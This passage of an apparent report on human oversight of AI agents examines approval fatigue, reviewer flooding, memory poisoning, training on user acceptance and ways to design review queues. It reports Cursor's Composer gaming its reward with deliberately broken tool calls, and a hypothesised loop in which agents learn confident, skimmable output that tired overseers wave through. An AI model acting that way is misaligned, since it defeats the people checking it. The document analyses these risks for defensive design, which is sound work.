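3. Training makes the agent more likely to produce whatever people approve, such as confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim.
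4. The next plan is harder to review properly, so the overseer scrutinises it even less.

This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever a company rewards approval as a stand-in for correct, well-scrutinised action. An attacker could also start the loop by flooding reviewers.

Mitchell and colleagues cite no agent that has completed the full loop, though there is separate evidence for some of the steps. Users of coding agents approve nearly everything, and the April 2025 ChatGPT update suggests that training on users' approval can make a model more agreeable. But ChatGPT's users were rating answers, not permitting actions, and OpenAI didn't attribute the model's behavior to user fatigue.

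### How little an approval tells

Suppose that 1% of an agent's actions are dangerous and that reviewers approve 99% of the safe ones. Both figures are assumptions. Suppose also that they approve 86.4% of the dangerous ones, as Anthropic's paid testers did. Out of 100,000 actions, the results would be:

| | Approved | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 864 | 136 | 1,000 |
| Safe | 98,010 | 990 | 99,000 |
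| Total | 98,874 | 1,126 | 100,000 |

Of the 98,874 approved actions, 864 (about 0.87%) are dangerous, compared with 1% of actions before review. A system that stored every approved action as a good example would store those 864 dangerous ones too.

A refusal is more informative than an approval. About 12% of the refused actions are dangerous, twelve times the rate among all actions. But the other 88% are safe, so an agent that treated every refused action as a bad example would mostly learn to avoid safe actions.

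Repeated approvals don't help much either. Each independent approval multiplies the odds that the action is dangerous by 0.864 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.87, so it takes about five to halve the odds. Five approvals by the same person lower the odds less, because someone who didn't understand the command the first time probably still doesn't.

The problem is that the reviewers catch so few dangerous actions. If they caught 89%, as Anthropic's classifier did, and still approved 99% of the safe actions, only 0.11% of approved actions would be dangerous, and the approvals would be worth learning from.

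### Training on what users accept

Cursor, which makes a code editor, has described how it learns from acceptance. Its Tab feature predicts a developer's next edit, and the developer accepts the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the method with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is:

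0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore learns to make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and other factors. When Jain wrote, Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day, and Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next training step. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and developers accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

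This simplified reward has no term for whether the code is correct. Suppose careful developers accept a certain kind of flawed suggestion 20% of the time, and tired ones accept it 40% of the time. The average reward for showing it is −0.05 with the careful developers and +0.15 with the tired ones. The model would learn to hide the suggestion from the first group and show it to the second.

A user's failure to respond can also produce misleading feedback. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version of this kind of training, in which the software reports a rejection if the user doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. If a developer stops to answer the phone, the model is trained as if the suggestion were bad.

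According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, focusing heavily on acceptance rates could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also trains its Copilot assistant to write text that developers accept and then keep.

Cursor uses a similar approach for Composer, its full coding agent. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company turns users' responses into rewards and can release a new version every five hours. In an A/B test, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. Whether an edit stays is a better measure than whether someone accepted it, because the developer has had more time to find mistakes, but insecure code also stays if nobody notices the problem.

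Composer twice learned to avoid bad feedback instead of doing better work:

- Cursor at first discarded examples in which the agent had called a tool incorrectly. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because it never received a penalty for them.
- Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The developers noticed that it was editing less and changed the reward.

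Of these accounts, the second case is the closest to Mitchell and colleagues' loop, since training on users' reactions changed how the agent dealt with the person supervising it. But the agent asked for more attention, whereas Mitchell and colleagues expect it to ask for less, and no tired reviewers were involved.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in real use than in a simulation, because users who are trying to get something done are less forgiving. This is plausible for failures that users can see, such as an unfinished task, but less so for a harmful command that the user approved without understanding it. Neither Cursor account mentions training on answers to permission prompts, so the accounts explain how learning from acceptance works but don't show that a company applies it to approval gates.

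### Corrections that stay in memory

An agent can also learn without any training, by saving corrections in its memory, like the finance officer's ruling on taxi receipts.

Most experiments on poisoned memory test false text from documents and tools, not false corrections from people. In *MemoryDojo* (2026), the attacker adds text once to something the agent reads, and never touches the user's requests or the memory software. The agent may then save that text to its memory and retrieve it in later sessions. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) argues that this kind of attack is more realistic than earlier ones, which required access to the memory or to the user's agent, and that few researchers have worked on defences. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) tested six classes of memory attack on two agents and reports an average success rate of 50.46%. It also found that existing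 prompt-injection defences failed to address these attacks.

Bad corrections from a human reviewer could be harder to defend against than instructions in a receipt. A company can tell its agent to distrust instructions from a receipt, but the officer's corrections are supposed to override what the agent believed. If she makes a careless correction, or an attacker makes one from her account, checking the record's source won't reveal the problem, because the record will show an authorised reviewer.

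OWASP describes a gradual version of this attack in a hypothetical example, also involving an agent that processes expense claims. The attacker repeatedly submits slightly altered fraudulent transactions. The agent flags them at first, but its adaptive learning eventually leads it to approve them as normal. In a separate scenario for the same system, hidden instructions make the agent escalate thousands of unimportant requests, and the reviewers hurriedly approve a large fraud among them. OWASP doesn't combine the two scenarios, but an agent that learned from those approvals would learn that the fraud was acceptable.

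Gradual manipulation works if the agent judges each claim against recently approved claims. Suppose the highest approved hotel bill is €100 a night, and a reviewer approves eight more, each 10% above the last. The highest approved bill is now €214, although no single increase looked large. If the agent compared every claim with the nightly limit in the travel policy, the approvals would not change the limit.

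### Rules that silence dismissed alerts

When analysts in a security operations centre keep dismissing the same alert, someone often adds an exclusion so that the detection rule no longer fires in that circumstance. The dismissals have then changed what the monitoring system detects. This process doesn't require AI, and it has a much longer public record than agents learning from approvals.

*The Exclusion Ratchet* measures what happens to exclusions over time in SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules that many organisations use. The researchers compared each version of a rule with the next, covering 8,234 revisions to the logic of 2,355 rules between December 2016 and April 2026. They counted a revision as a suppression if it added exclusions without adding anything new for the rule to detect.

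To check the method, one researcher tried to label 120 revisions by hand, without seeing the maintainers' comments. Among the detected suppressions that the researcher could judge, 83% were genuine, and the method found an estimated 91% of all suppressions. But 27 of the 120 revisions were too unclear to label, and nobody repeated the labelling independently.

Maintainers added exclusions in 1,642 revisions and removed them in 304, a ratio of 5.4 to 1. Of the 559 rules whose exclusions ever changed, 481 ended up excluding more than they had at first, and only 37 ended up excluding less. The average number of net exclusions per rule rose from less than 0.1 in the early years to about 0.57 in 2026, even as the collection grew.

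An estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force three years after a maintainer added them, and about half of the removals came within six months. The researchers suggest, but didn't test, that exclusions last because people review a rule when it raises alerts, and an exclusion removes the alerts that would have prompted someone to reconsider it.

Maintainers were no more likely to revisit an exclusion when it applied to the only rule covering an attack technique than when another rule also covered that technique. Only 71 exclusions applied to a technique's only rule, so the study could have missed a moderate difference.

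One rule flags programs that load a Windows component used in backups, because ransomware often loads it just before encrypting files. In October 2022 the rule's maintainers excluded everything in the computer's main program folders. In a comment, they asked users to replace this with an exclusion for the specific backup software they run, but the broad exclusion was still there three and a half years later. Any organisation that copies the rule without reading the comment also copies the exclusion.

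Some exclusions would be easy for an attacker to use. The researchers looked at 5,336 excluded file names and locations. A program without special privileges could match 64.1% of them by choosing the right file name. The researchers found no evidence that anyone had done so.

The study doesn't show that the exclusions were mistakes. Many silence alerts about legitimate software, and the researchers couldn't see the networks where the rules run. It also can't show how many exclusions began with an overloaded analyst. Maintainers gave reasons such as false positives or noise in 31% of the suppressions whose comments the researchers could match, compared with 3% of other revisions, but most comments were very short. SigmaHQ is also not a working security team, and such a team might review its exclusions more or less often.

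An attacker could try to create such an exclusion by triggering harmless alerts until somebody silences them. If exclusions created this way last as long as ordinary ones, the attacker could wait months before using one.

### Keeping bad feedback from lasting

#### Recording who decided and under what load

OWASP recommends logging when people overrule an agent, looking for patterns in each reviewer's decisions, and flagging risky requests that someone first refused and later approved. A company whose agent learns from these decisions should also record how many requests the reviewer had already answered and how long each decision took. If the company later discovers that an attacker flooded reviewers on Tuesday, it can find everything the agent learned from Tuesday's approvals.

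Giving less weight to tired reviewers would not be enough. Anthropic's testers caught 17% of dangerous actions early in a session and 5% later. At those rates, with the same assumptions as before, 0.84% of early approvals and 0.96% of late ones would be dangerous, so neither group would be much safer than actions approved without review.

Discarding all feedback from a busy period could also backfire, because without the refusals the agent would receive no penalty for bad actions in those hours. Composer exploited a similar gap with its broken tool calls. It would be safer to discard the approvals and keep the refusals for someone to check. No source here tests any of these measures.

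#### Separating permission from quality

"Allow" gives the agent permission to do something now, but it doesn't mean that the action was a good idea. A user may allow a command just to find out what it does. Wu and colleagues point out that coding agents have the same developer judge both the code and the agent's actions within one task. A system that learns from the developer should store the two judgements separately.

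The company could then learn about quality from a later question or from the outcome, such as whether the finance office had to recover a payment. GitHub and Cursor partly do this by measuring what developers keep. Both report improvements for their products, but neither reports a test with overloaded or dishonest users.

#### Letting memories and exclusions expire

*The Exclusion Ratchet* proposes that each exclusion carry an expiry or review date, but doesn't test the idea. Expiry dates would make someone decide whether to keep each exclusion, and they could also be added to rules in an agent's memory. But people who added exclusions because they had too much to do would then have more work, and might renew everything without reading it.

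To keep that work manageable, the study suggests that reviewers start with the 657 file-related values (about 12%) that are both broad and easy for an attacker to match. They can skip the 18% that are narrow and require special privileges to match.

#### Checking samples independently

Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers should train on approvals only if they audit them against independent measures of oversight quality. If 0.87% of approved actions are dangerous, as in the earlier calculation, a careful checker would find one in about every 115 and would need to examine about 340 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Refused actions are a better source of dangerous examples, since about one in eight is dangerous, but checking them doesn't reveal what reviewers missed.

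Cursor tests each new version of Composer before releasing it, and Jackson and colleagues say that monitoring caught the fall in editing. This is useful experience from a real product, but not a controlled test. A fall in editing is also easier to spot than a few bad approvals.

#### Undoing what the agent learned

Researchers have tested this defence more directly than the others, but only for memory. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) examined five agent memory systems, several of which keep an old record after an update and mark it as no longer valid. They gave each system a withdrawn company policy and its replacement, then asked an agent to make a decision. In one of the nine scenarios, the old policy let a single operator transfer up to $1,000,000.

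None of the five systems enforced the withdrawal in every case. Some never recorded it, and one recorded it but didn't report it to the application. Two returned both policies and ranked the withdrawn one above the current one in every scenario. Agents using those two systems chose the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials. The agents couldn't tell which policy was current, because applications normally pass an agent the text of a record without its status.

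Shen and colleagues then built a guard that checks records as the agent retrieves them. It withheld the old policy whenever the system showed that the policy was invalid or the two records gave incompatible values. The guard can't help if the system never recorded the withdrawal and the conflict isn't obvious. These tests involved no attacker, but a false correction that a company had withdrawn could plausibly come back in the same way.

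Once a model has trained on false feedback, the company has to return to an earlier version or train again without that feedback, because deleting the record doesn't undo the training. If Cursor released a version of Composer every five hours and discovered false feedback after a week, it would already have built more than thirty versions on that feedback. Going back would also discard what the model had learned from honest users that week, unless the company had kept their feedback and could train on it again.

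## Designing human review that withstands high volume

A company can't stop attackers from sending requests, but it can decide in advance how many of them reach a person and what happens to the rest. The expense office could build its review process in this order:

1. Restrict what the agent can do.
2. Let fixed rules settle the routine claims.
3. Send the finance officer only the claims that need her judgement.
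4. Limit how many requests any one claimant can cause.
5. When her queue is full, hold the remaining payments until someone has time to review them.

Most of the evidence for these steps comes from hospitals, airports and psychology laboratories. It is stronger on why people miss things than on which remedies work for people supervising an agent.

### Leaving fewer requests for people

Reviewers don't need to approve actions that the agent can't take. The company could let the agent pay only into bank accounts that employees registered at least a month ago, so that a hidden instruction in a receipt can't redirect the money. It could also hold approved payments until the end of the day, which gives the officer a few hours to cancel a mistake.

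Rules can then approve or refuse the claims that have a clear answer. If two claims carry the same receipt number, software can send the second one back without human review. A rule based on the size of a single claim is easy to get around, because an attacker can split €2,000 into five claims of €400 and stay below the €500 approval gate. The rule should also limit each claimant's monthly total.

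*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government, suggests letting automated policy handle low-risk actions that are easy to undo. Under this framework, people should still review actions that are high-impact, irreversible, unfamiliar or directed outside the organisation, and those where the system has low confidence.

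Some products already work roughly like this. OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator asked users to confirm actions with real-world consequences, required them to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some high-risk tasks.

OWASP recommends ranking the remaining requests by a score for how far the AI can be trusted. If that score depends on the agent's own account of a claim, an attacker who controls the agent can push a bad claim down the list. The company should calculate the score from records the agent can't change, such as the claimant's bank details and past claims.

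### What hospital alerts show about workload and severity

Doctors have worked with automated warnings for decades. When a doctor prescribes a drug or opens a patient's record, software may warn that two drugs interact badly or remind the doctor that a vaccination is due. Doctors get far more of these alerts than they act on, even though nobody floods the systems on purpose.

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, analysed three and a half years of records from 112 clinicians at primary care centres in and around New York City. The typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year and accepted about 19% of them. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any one reminder.

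That is a relative drop, and if extra reminders cause it, it is large enough to make them counterproductive. Suppose a clinician gets three reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them, or 0.60 per visit. With a fourth reminder, the acceptance rate would fall to 14%, and the clinician would accept only 0.56 per visit. The extra reminders may not be the cause, because Ancker and colleagues compared different clinicians, and those who received more reminders may also have had patients for whom the reminders were less useful.

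About a quarter of the reminders were repeats, meaning they had already appeared for the same patient and clinician that year. Acceptance was also 10% lower for each additional five percentage points of repeats. The expense system could avoid some repetition by recording that the officer has already checked a particular conference hotel, provided that the record expires.

The number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year made no measurable difference. Clinicians also didn't gradually stop responding to six newly introduced reminders, as they would have if they had become used to them. These results suggest that a company should worry more about how many questions it attaches to each decision than about the reviewer's total workload. However, annual totals can't show how people behave during a sudden surge in work, which is what a flood would cause.

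The study provides much less evidence about drug alerts, because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them. Ignoring an alert isn't necessarily careless. *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* found that only one alert in eleven justified action before the next regular visit.

Sorting alerts by severity should help clinicians find the few that matter. *Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared responses to drug-interaction alerts in hospitals with and without severity levels. According to a later summary in *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review (DUR)*, clinicians accepted 100% of the most severe alerts when the system sorted them by severity, compared with 34% when it didn't.

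Those figures are hard to interpret. The comparison involved two hospitals, which may have differed in other ways. A hospital would also get a rate of exactly 100% if its software didn't allow clinicians to override the most severe alerts. The improvement would then come from the block, and would be little evidence that people pay more attention to sorted alerts. Either explanation supports treating the worst cases separately, but a company that only added a red label shouldn't expect the same result.

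A 2026 review, *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, describes three measures as feasible in single-site studies: assigning severity levels to alerts, requiring a reason for overriding a serious alert, and using software to hide alerts that a particular doctor tends to ignore. Hiding alerts this way would be risky in the expense office, because the warnings an officer sees would depend on what she tends to ignore when tired.

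### Why people miss rare problems

People are much more likely to miss something when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the effect occurs even in trained radiologists and airport security officers.

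Part of the reason is that people give up sooner. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains that when threats are rare, baggage screeners look at fewer objects in each image and decide more quickly that nothing is there. The title of a 2026 paper, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, gives a different main cause. Both explanations could be true, since someone whose mind is wandering may also stop looking early.

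Telling people to slow down doesn't solve the problem. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists remedies that failed to remove the effect in earlier experiments. Researchers made people wait before answering, showed them which parts of the image they hadn't looked at, and split each image into two halves. Disabling the "allow" button for ten seconds probably wouldn't work either.

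The company can instead use rules to settle harmless claims, which raises the share of fraudulent ones in the officer's queue. If one claim in 1,000 is fraudulent and the rules correctly settle 90% of the harmless ones, about one in 100 of the claims that reach her is fraudulent. She has fewer claims to read, and her reviews are more likely to turn up fraud.

This might not make the officer more careful. In Yan's experiment, people who saw only the riskier requests were no better at refusing the harmful ones than people who saw every request. Judging whether a payment is legitimate also differs from spotting a gun in an X-ray image, because she can look straight at a forged receipt and still think it is real.

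### Limits and full queues

Suppose an attacker uses three stolen employee accounts to submit 120 claims each on a day when the officer gets her usual 40 requests. She would have 400 requests to review in her two hours, or about 18 seconds for each. If each claimant can generate at most five requests a day, only 15 of the attacker's claims reach her. She can then review 40 of the 55 requests that day, and the other 15 wait until the next day. The system holds the attacker's remaining 345 claims and warns the security team that three accounts have suddenly filed 120 claims each.

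The limit on review requests has to apply separately to each person or document that causes them. All the requests come from the same agent, so a limit on the agent would let an attacker use up everyone's allowance. OWASP recommends thresholds for the number of notifications and requests an AI system generates, but doesn't say how to divide them among sources or what should happen to the excess.

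An honest employee who returns from a long trip with twelve receipts would also hit the limit. The system could treat the whole trip as one request, which is easier to judge anyway.

A well-prepared attacker can still fill the queue. If 72 accounts each filed five claims, all 360 would get through the limit. The result then depends on how the company has decided to handle requests that nobody has time to read.

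| Rule for a full queue | The attacker's fraudulent claim | Honest claims |
|---|---|---|
| Approve automatically | Paid without review | Paid on time |
| Tell the officer to hurry | Paid if she misses it in eighteen seconds | Mostly paid on time |
| Hold until someone reviews it | Waits for a normal review | Paid late |

Automatic approval is the worst way to handle a full queue, because an attacker no longer has to deceive anyone. They only have to submit enough claims to fill the queue, however careful the reviewer is. Treating a request as approved when nobody answers within an hour has the same flaw.

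If the system holds the payments, the attacker causes a delay but doesn't get the money. The delay is still harmful, and it is all some attackers want. But a late payment is easier to fix than a fraudulent one, and the company has time to notice the attack while the claims wait.

The delay can last much longer than the flood. If the officer can review forty claims a day and forty new ones arrive every day, she will never clear the 360 that are waiting. If she could review fifty a day, clearing the backlog would take 36 working days. Two colleagues who each reviewed forty a day could clear it in four and a half. A company therefore needs people it can call on at short notice, or a reliable way to reject claims as a group once it knows they came from stolen accounts.

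Reid and colleagues call the general problem "oversight saturation", in which agents act faster than people can check them and review becomes a reflex. They warn that it can go unnoticed for a long time before anything goes wrong. Their main remedy is a maximum load for each reviewer, set separately for each risk level and time period. When requests exceed it, the system must slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or bring in more reviewers. This is more complete than a cap on notifications because it specifies what to do when reviewers run out of time.

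A company still has to find the maximum. The capacity formula in Turan's simulation puts it at the point where reviewers start to tire, but nobody has measured that point for people supervising agents. Reid and colleagues suggest tracking the age of the queue, the time spent on each decision and how often reviewers overrule the agent. None of these measures accuracy directly. The English mammogram specialists, for example, got faster without measurably missing more cancers.

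Holding an action until a person reviews it is also the wrong default for some actions. If a security agent asks to disconnect a server that an intruder is using, waiting gives the intruder more time. For protective actions like this, the company could let the agent act immediately, then reverse the action after an hour unless a person confirms it. The company should choose the default for each type of action before an attack, because during one there will be pressure to approve everything without checking.

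If urgent requests have a separate queue, the system should take deadlines from the company's own records, such as the due date on a supplier's contract. OWASP's flooding scenario includes artificial time pressure, so an attacker would otherwise mark every request as urgent.

### What the reviewer sees

#### Related changes together

Mitchell and colleagues recommend batch review, in which the agent completes a logical unit of work and then shows all the changes at once. The finance officer might see the flight, hotel and taxi claims for one business trip together. She would make one decision instead of six, and she could notice that the hotel is in a different city from the flight, which she might miss if the claims arrived an hour apart.

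Batch review works only if nothing takes effect before the reviewer approves it. If an agent pays each expense claim immediately, it can still show the reviewer a summary of the trip, but by then it's too late to refuse any of the claims. Large batches also let an attacker hide one bad payment among fifty good ones. The system should keep batches small and set aside anything unusual, such as a payment to a new bank account, for a separate decision.

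#### Records instead of the agent's account

The officer should see the original receipt, the bank account on file and the relevant line of the travel policy. Software can copy all three from the company's systems without involving the agent.

Published recommendations conflict on the use of AI-written explanations. OWASP suggests short ones so that reviewers can decide faster. Mitchell and colleagues warn that agents can misrepresent their own behaviour, and propose checking their summaries against the raw logs. OWASP's approach is dangerous when an attacker may control the agent, a case that OWASP's playbook is also meant to cover.

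Raw records can also be hard to follow. Reid and colleagues point out that when several agents work together, no single log shows everything that happened. They recommend tools that search, group and visualise the records, and a standard form for each handover that states who passed which task to whom. The form can make the records readable if software fills it in from the actual messages, but if the agents fill it in, the reviewer again has to trust their account.

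The best evidence that better information helps reviewers comes from the experiment by Hossain and colleagues. A fuller account of the earlier steps more than halved the share of unsafe requests that people approved, but doubled the time they took. A company that wants this benefit has to halve the number of requests or double the time reviewers have for them.

#### A judgement before the recommendation

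Mitchell and colleagues also recommend pre-commitment, which means that reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's. In the expense office it could work as follows:

1. The officer sees the receipt, the policy and the bank details.
2. She chooses "allow", "refuse" or "unsure".
3. The system shows the agent's recommendation.
4. If the two differ, she looks again or passes the claim to a colleague.

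This should reduce anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. It also records how often the officer changes her answer to match the agent's. If she does so in nine out of ten disagreements, the company learns that her approval adds very little.

Pre-commitment is hard to apply at an approval gate because the officer can infer from each request that the agent has decided in favor of payment. To hide the agent's view, the company would have to mix in claims that the agent plans to refuse, which would give her more to read. The extra reading is justified only for a small number of expensive decisions.

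For high-stakes decisions, Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking questions such as "what evidence would change your mind?" A reviewer who has to answer that forty times a day will soon paste in the same answer each time. They also cite early evidence that users dislike systems that reduce overreliance, so vendors may be reluctant to offer such systems.

### Second reviewers, breaks and the authority to refuse

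A second reviewer can catch what the first one misses. Suppose either reviewer can refuse a claim and their mistakes are unrelated. If each catches 60% of bad claims, together they catch 84%. If each also wrongly refuses 5% of good claims, together they wrongly refuse almost 10%.

Two reviewers who read the same misleading summary are likely to make the same error, and each may rely on the other to be careful. Becker and colleagues report mixed results from laboratory studies of rare targets. In one study, adding a second searcher reduced the low-prevalence effect, but in another it didn't. The second reviewer should therefore work from the original records without knowing the first reviewer's decision. Each double check takes up two places in the queue, so a company would reserve double checks for large payments and changes of bank details.

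Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and shifts for long-running work. Breaks are sensible and easy to arrange, but the studies of mammogram specialists and airport screeners give little reason to think they prevent many misses.

A better reason for rotation is that people forget how to do work they only supervise. The officer could process ten claims a week from start to finish without the agent, so that she has at least some recent practice checking receipts against the policy when four hundred claims arrive at once. Reid and colleagues similarly advise keeping some decisions for people, partly to maintain their skills.

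None of this helps if refusing a claim counts against the reviewer. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers not benefit from the output they approve, and that employers remove targets that penalize scrutiny. A sales manager who shares his team's bonus shouldn't approve its dinners. If the company measures the officer by claims closed per hour, it rewards her for approving them, because each refusal means writing to the claimant and dealing with the reply.

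Reid and colleagues say reviewers also need the power to pause a workflow, take tools away from an agent, reverse staged actions and return to manual work. Without that power, the officer could only refuse a compromised agent's claims one at a time while the agent kept producing more.

### Planted test items

Airports test their screeners during ordinary work. A system called Threat Image Projection inserts an image of a gun or explosive into the X-ray of a traveller's bag. When the screener spots it, the system immediately identifies it as a test. According to Becker and colleagues, many countries require the system, and screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take further training.

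A company can do the same with agent approvals. It could put 30 false claims with altered receipts into the officer's queue over a month and make sure the payment system rejects them even if she approves them. If she catches 9, her measured detection rate is 30%, but with so few items, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 17% to 48%.

If she catches 15 of 30 the next month, the apparent improvement could easily be chance. The company would need about 300 items to narrow the interval to between 25% and 35%. It could reach that number sooner by combining several reviewers' results, which would measure the process instead of the person and make the tests less threatening. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people start to work towards whatever their employer measures.

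They suggest that missed items could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. With only a few items a month, a company should be slow to draw conclusions about one person. Comparing the whole team's detection rates on quiet and busy days would be more useful. Reid and colleagues propose a related test with real past cases. People first judge the cases with plenty of time, and the company then compares the results with what reviewers catch under their normal load. The difference shows how much the workload reduces detection.

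#### Whether the tests also improve detection

Planted items may help people find real problems. Becker and colleagues asked 102 students to look for the letter T among shapes like the letter L. In the ordinary version, 10% of 250 images contained a T. In the other version, the researchers added 50 images with known answers and told students afterwards whether each contained a T. Students found more of the real targets in this version, and false alarms remained rare.

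In another experiment, students searched for either a T or an O. The more often a letter appeared in the planted images, the more the students improved at finding it. Eye tracking suggested that the tests drew their attention to shapes like the planted ones and did not make them search more thoroughly. A finance officer who is tested only with altered receipts might therefore get better at finding altered receipts but no better at noticing a false supplier. The company needs to vary the planted items and add new ones when it learns of new attacks.

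The benefit seems to come from making targets less rare, which would take a lot of extra work to copy. In the version where students got a planted image at random intervals, a quarter of the images contained a target. To reach that share in a queue where one claim in 1,000 is fraudulent, the company would have to add about 330 false claims for every 1,000 real ones, increasing the officer's work by a third. Thirty items among roughly 800 claims a month are enough for a rough measurement, but they probably wouldn't change how she searches.

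Other results are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tested seven remedies, and only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, but these also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases was no more sensitive than having two people read each scan.

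Test items planted in an agent's approval queue need two safeguards. The officer must report suspected fraud the same way whether or not she thinks it is a test. Otherwise, she may dismiss a real attack as an exercise. The company must also keep her decisions on test items out of anything the agent learns from.

### How the published recommendations differ

OWASP's guide covers human review in the fifth of its six playbooks. The other two sets of recommendations are broader, and the strongest part of each covers what the playbook handles least well.

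| | OWASP | Mitchell and colleagues | Reid and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too many requests | Cap them and spread them among reviewers | Breaks, rotation and shifts | Slow or pause agents, or add reviewers |
| What reviewers see | AI-written explanations | Grouped changes, with summaries checked against logs | Tools for searching the agents' records |
| Tests of reviewers | Patterns in how they overrule the AI | Planted errors, review times and audits | Planted errors and comparison with unhurried review |
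| Reviewers' skills | Not in the playbook | Regular work without AI | Some decisions kept for people |

The playbook focuses the most on attackers. It recommends tamper-proof logs and checks for manipulated goals, which the other two sources cover less or not at all in their advice on reviewers. But its advice on overload is mostly to send fewer notifications. Mitchell and colleagues focus the most on the reviewer, and they mark two of their ideas as new proposals. They suggest tracking whether reviewers still ask for more information when the stakes rise, and whether the agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as reviewers tire, which might show that the agent is learning to exploit them.

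After a meeting in Singapore in May 2026, researchers, companies and officials from 13 countries contributed to a consensus on AI safety research and added guidance on managing agents. They accept that people can't approve every action in a long task, and recommend human decisions at set points, chosen according to an action's risk, its sensitivity and how easy it is to undo. They also recommend combining these decisions with monitoring, batch review and help from other AI systems. The company can relax the approval requirements as an agent proves reliable.

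This gives companies a way to reduce the queue over time, but it depends on how they measure reliability. A long record of approvals may show only that reviewers were approving items without checking them. An attacker could also behave well until the company relaxes its requirements. Planted items and audits of completed payments would be a better basis for giving an agent more freedom, and the company should be ready to revoke it.

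### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to notice anomalies, interpret the output and stay alert to automation bias. They must also be able to decline to use the system, to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar control.

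These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those that screen job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules.

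Many agents in this field would not be covered even then. An agent that pays travel expenses or edits code is probably not high-risk under the Act, though one that decides who gets a loan would be.

The article doesn't specify how many requests a reviewer may handle or how many harmful actions a reviewer should catch. Mitchell and colleagues complain that rules of this kind list what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether they realistically can. Still, a company whose reviewers had a stop button but four hundred unread requests would find it hard to argue that its oversight was effective. Results from planted items would be better evidence for a regulator than a record of approvals.

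### Replacing routine approval or supporting the reviewer

One argument for replacing routine human approval is that people do it badly. In Anthropic's test, the classifier behind auto mode blocked many more dangerous commands than the paid testers did, and breaks or shorter queues would have prevented few of the testers' misses. Approving hundreds of harmless commands is also a poor use of people's time.

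Mitchell and colleagues want companies to support the overseer instead, and to treat people's need to stay attentive as seriously as the agent's abilities. Some people expect users to adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine only returns results for someone to judge, whereas an agent acts, and the user has to keep track of its plan while it is under way. They also reply to people who think better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary, arguing that nobody has yet demonstrated the advances this would take.

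They partly agree with a third objection, that better tools and explanations would solve the problem. But explanations can be wrong or make people trust a system too much, and no interface can fix a badly staffed team. Their case is weaker on remedies, because much of their evidence shows that oversight degrades and far less shows that their remedies would restore it.

The two sides disagree less about routine actions than it seems. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend automatic checks for anything that doesn't need judgement, and limits on what agents may do without approval. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves. The two sides disagree mainly about what happens to reviewers once software handles the rest. Reviewers who see only a few difficult cases may judge each one more carefully, or they may lose the knowledge they need to judge them at all.

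For actions that are common and easy to undo, the case for replacing human approval with software is strong, because human approval added so little protection. The company should spend the time it saves on the requests that people still review. Hossain and colleagues' results suggest that showing reviewers better evidence would help more than asking them to concentrate harder. The company also has to check a sample of the actions the software allowed, since an attacker who finds a gap can use it repeatedly.

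### Practices that still need trials

For several practices in this design, the frameworks that recommend them report no published trials with people who supervise AI agents. These practices include limits per source, holding actions when the queue is full, pre-commitment, rotation and enforced breaks. Anthropic has used planted commands to measure reviewers' performance, but not to study whether regular tests improve it. The frameworks also don't report whether a second reviewer helps when both reviewers depend on the same agent for information.

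Holding payments until someone reviews them stops unreviewed payments by definition, so that hardly needs an experiment. But nobody knows how people would behave while the queue grew. Reviewers might speed up despite the limit, or a manager might switch the rule off on the second day because employees were complaining.

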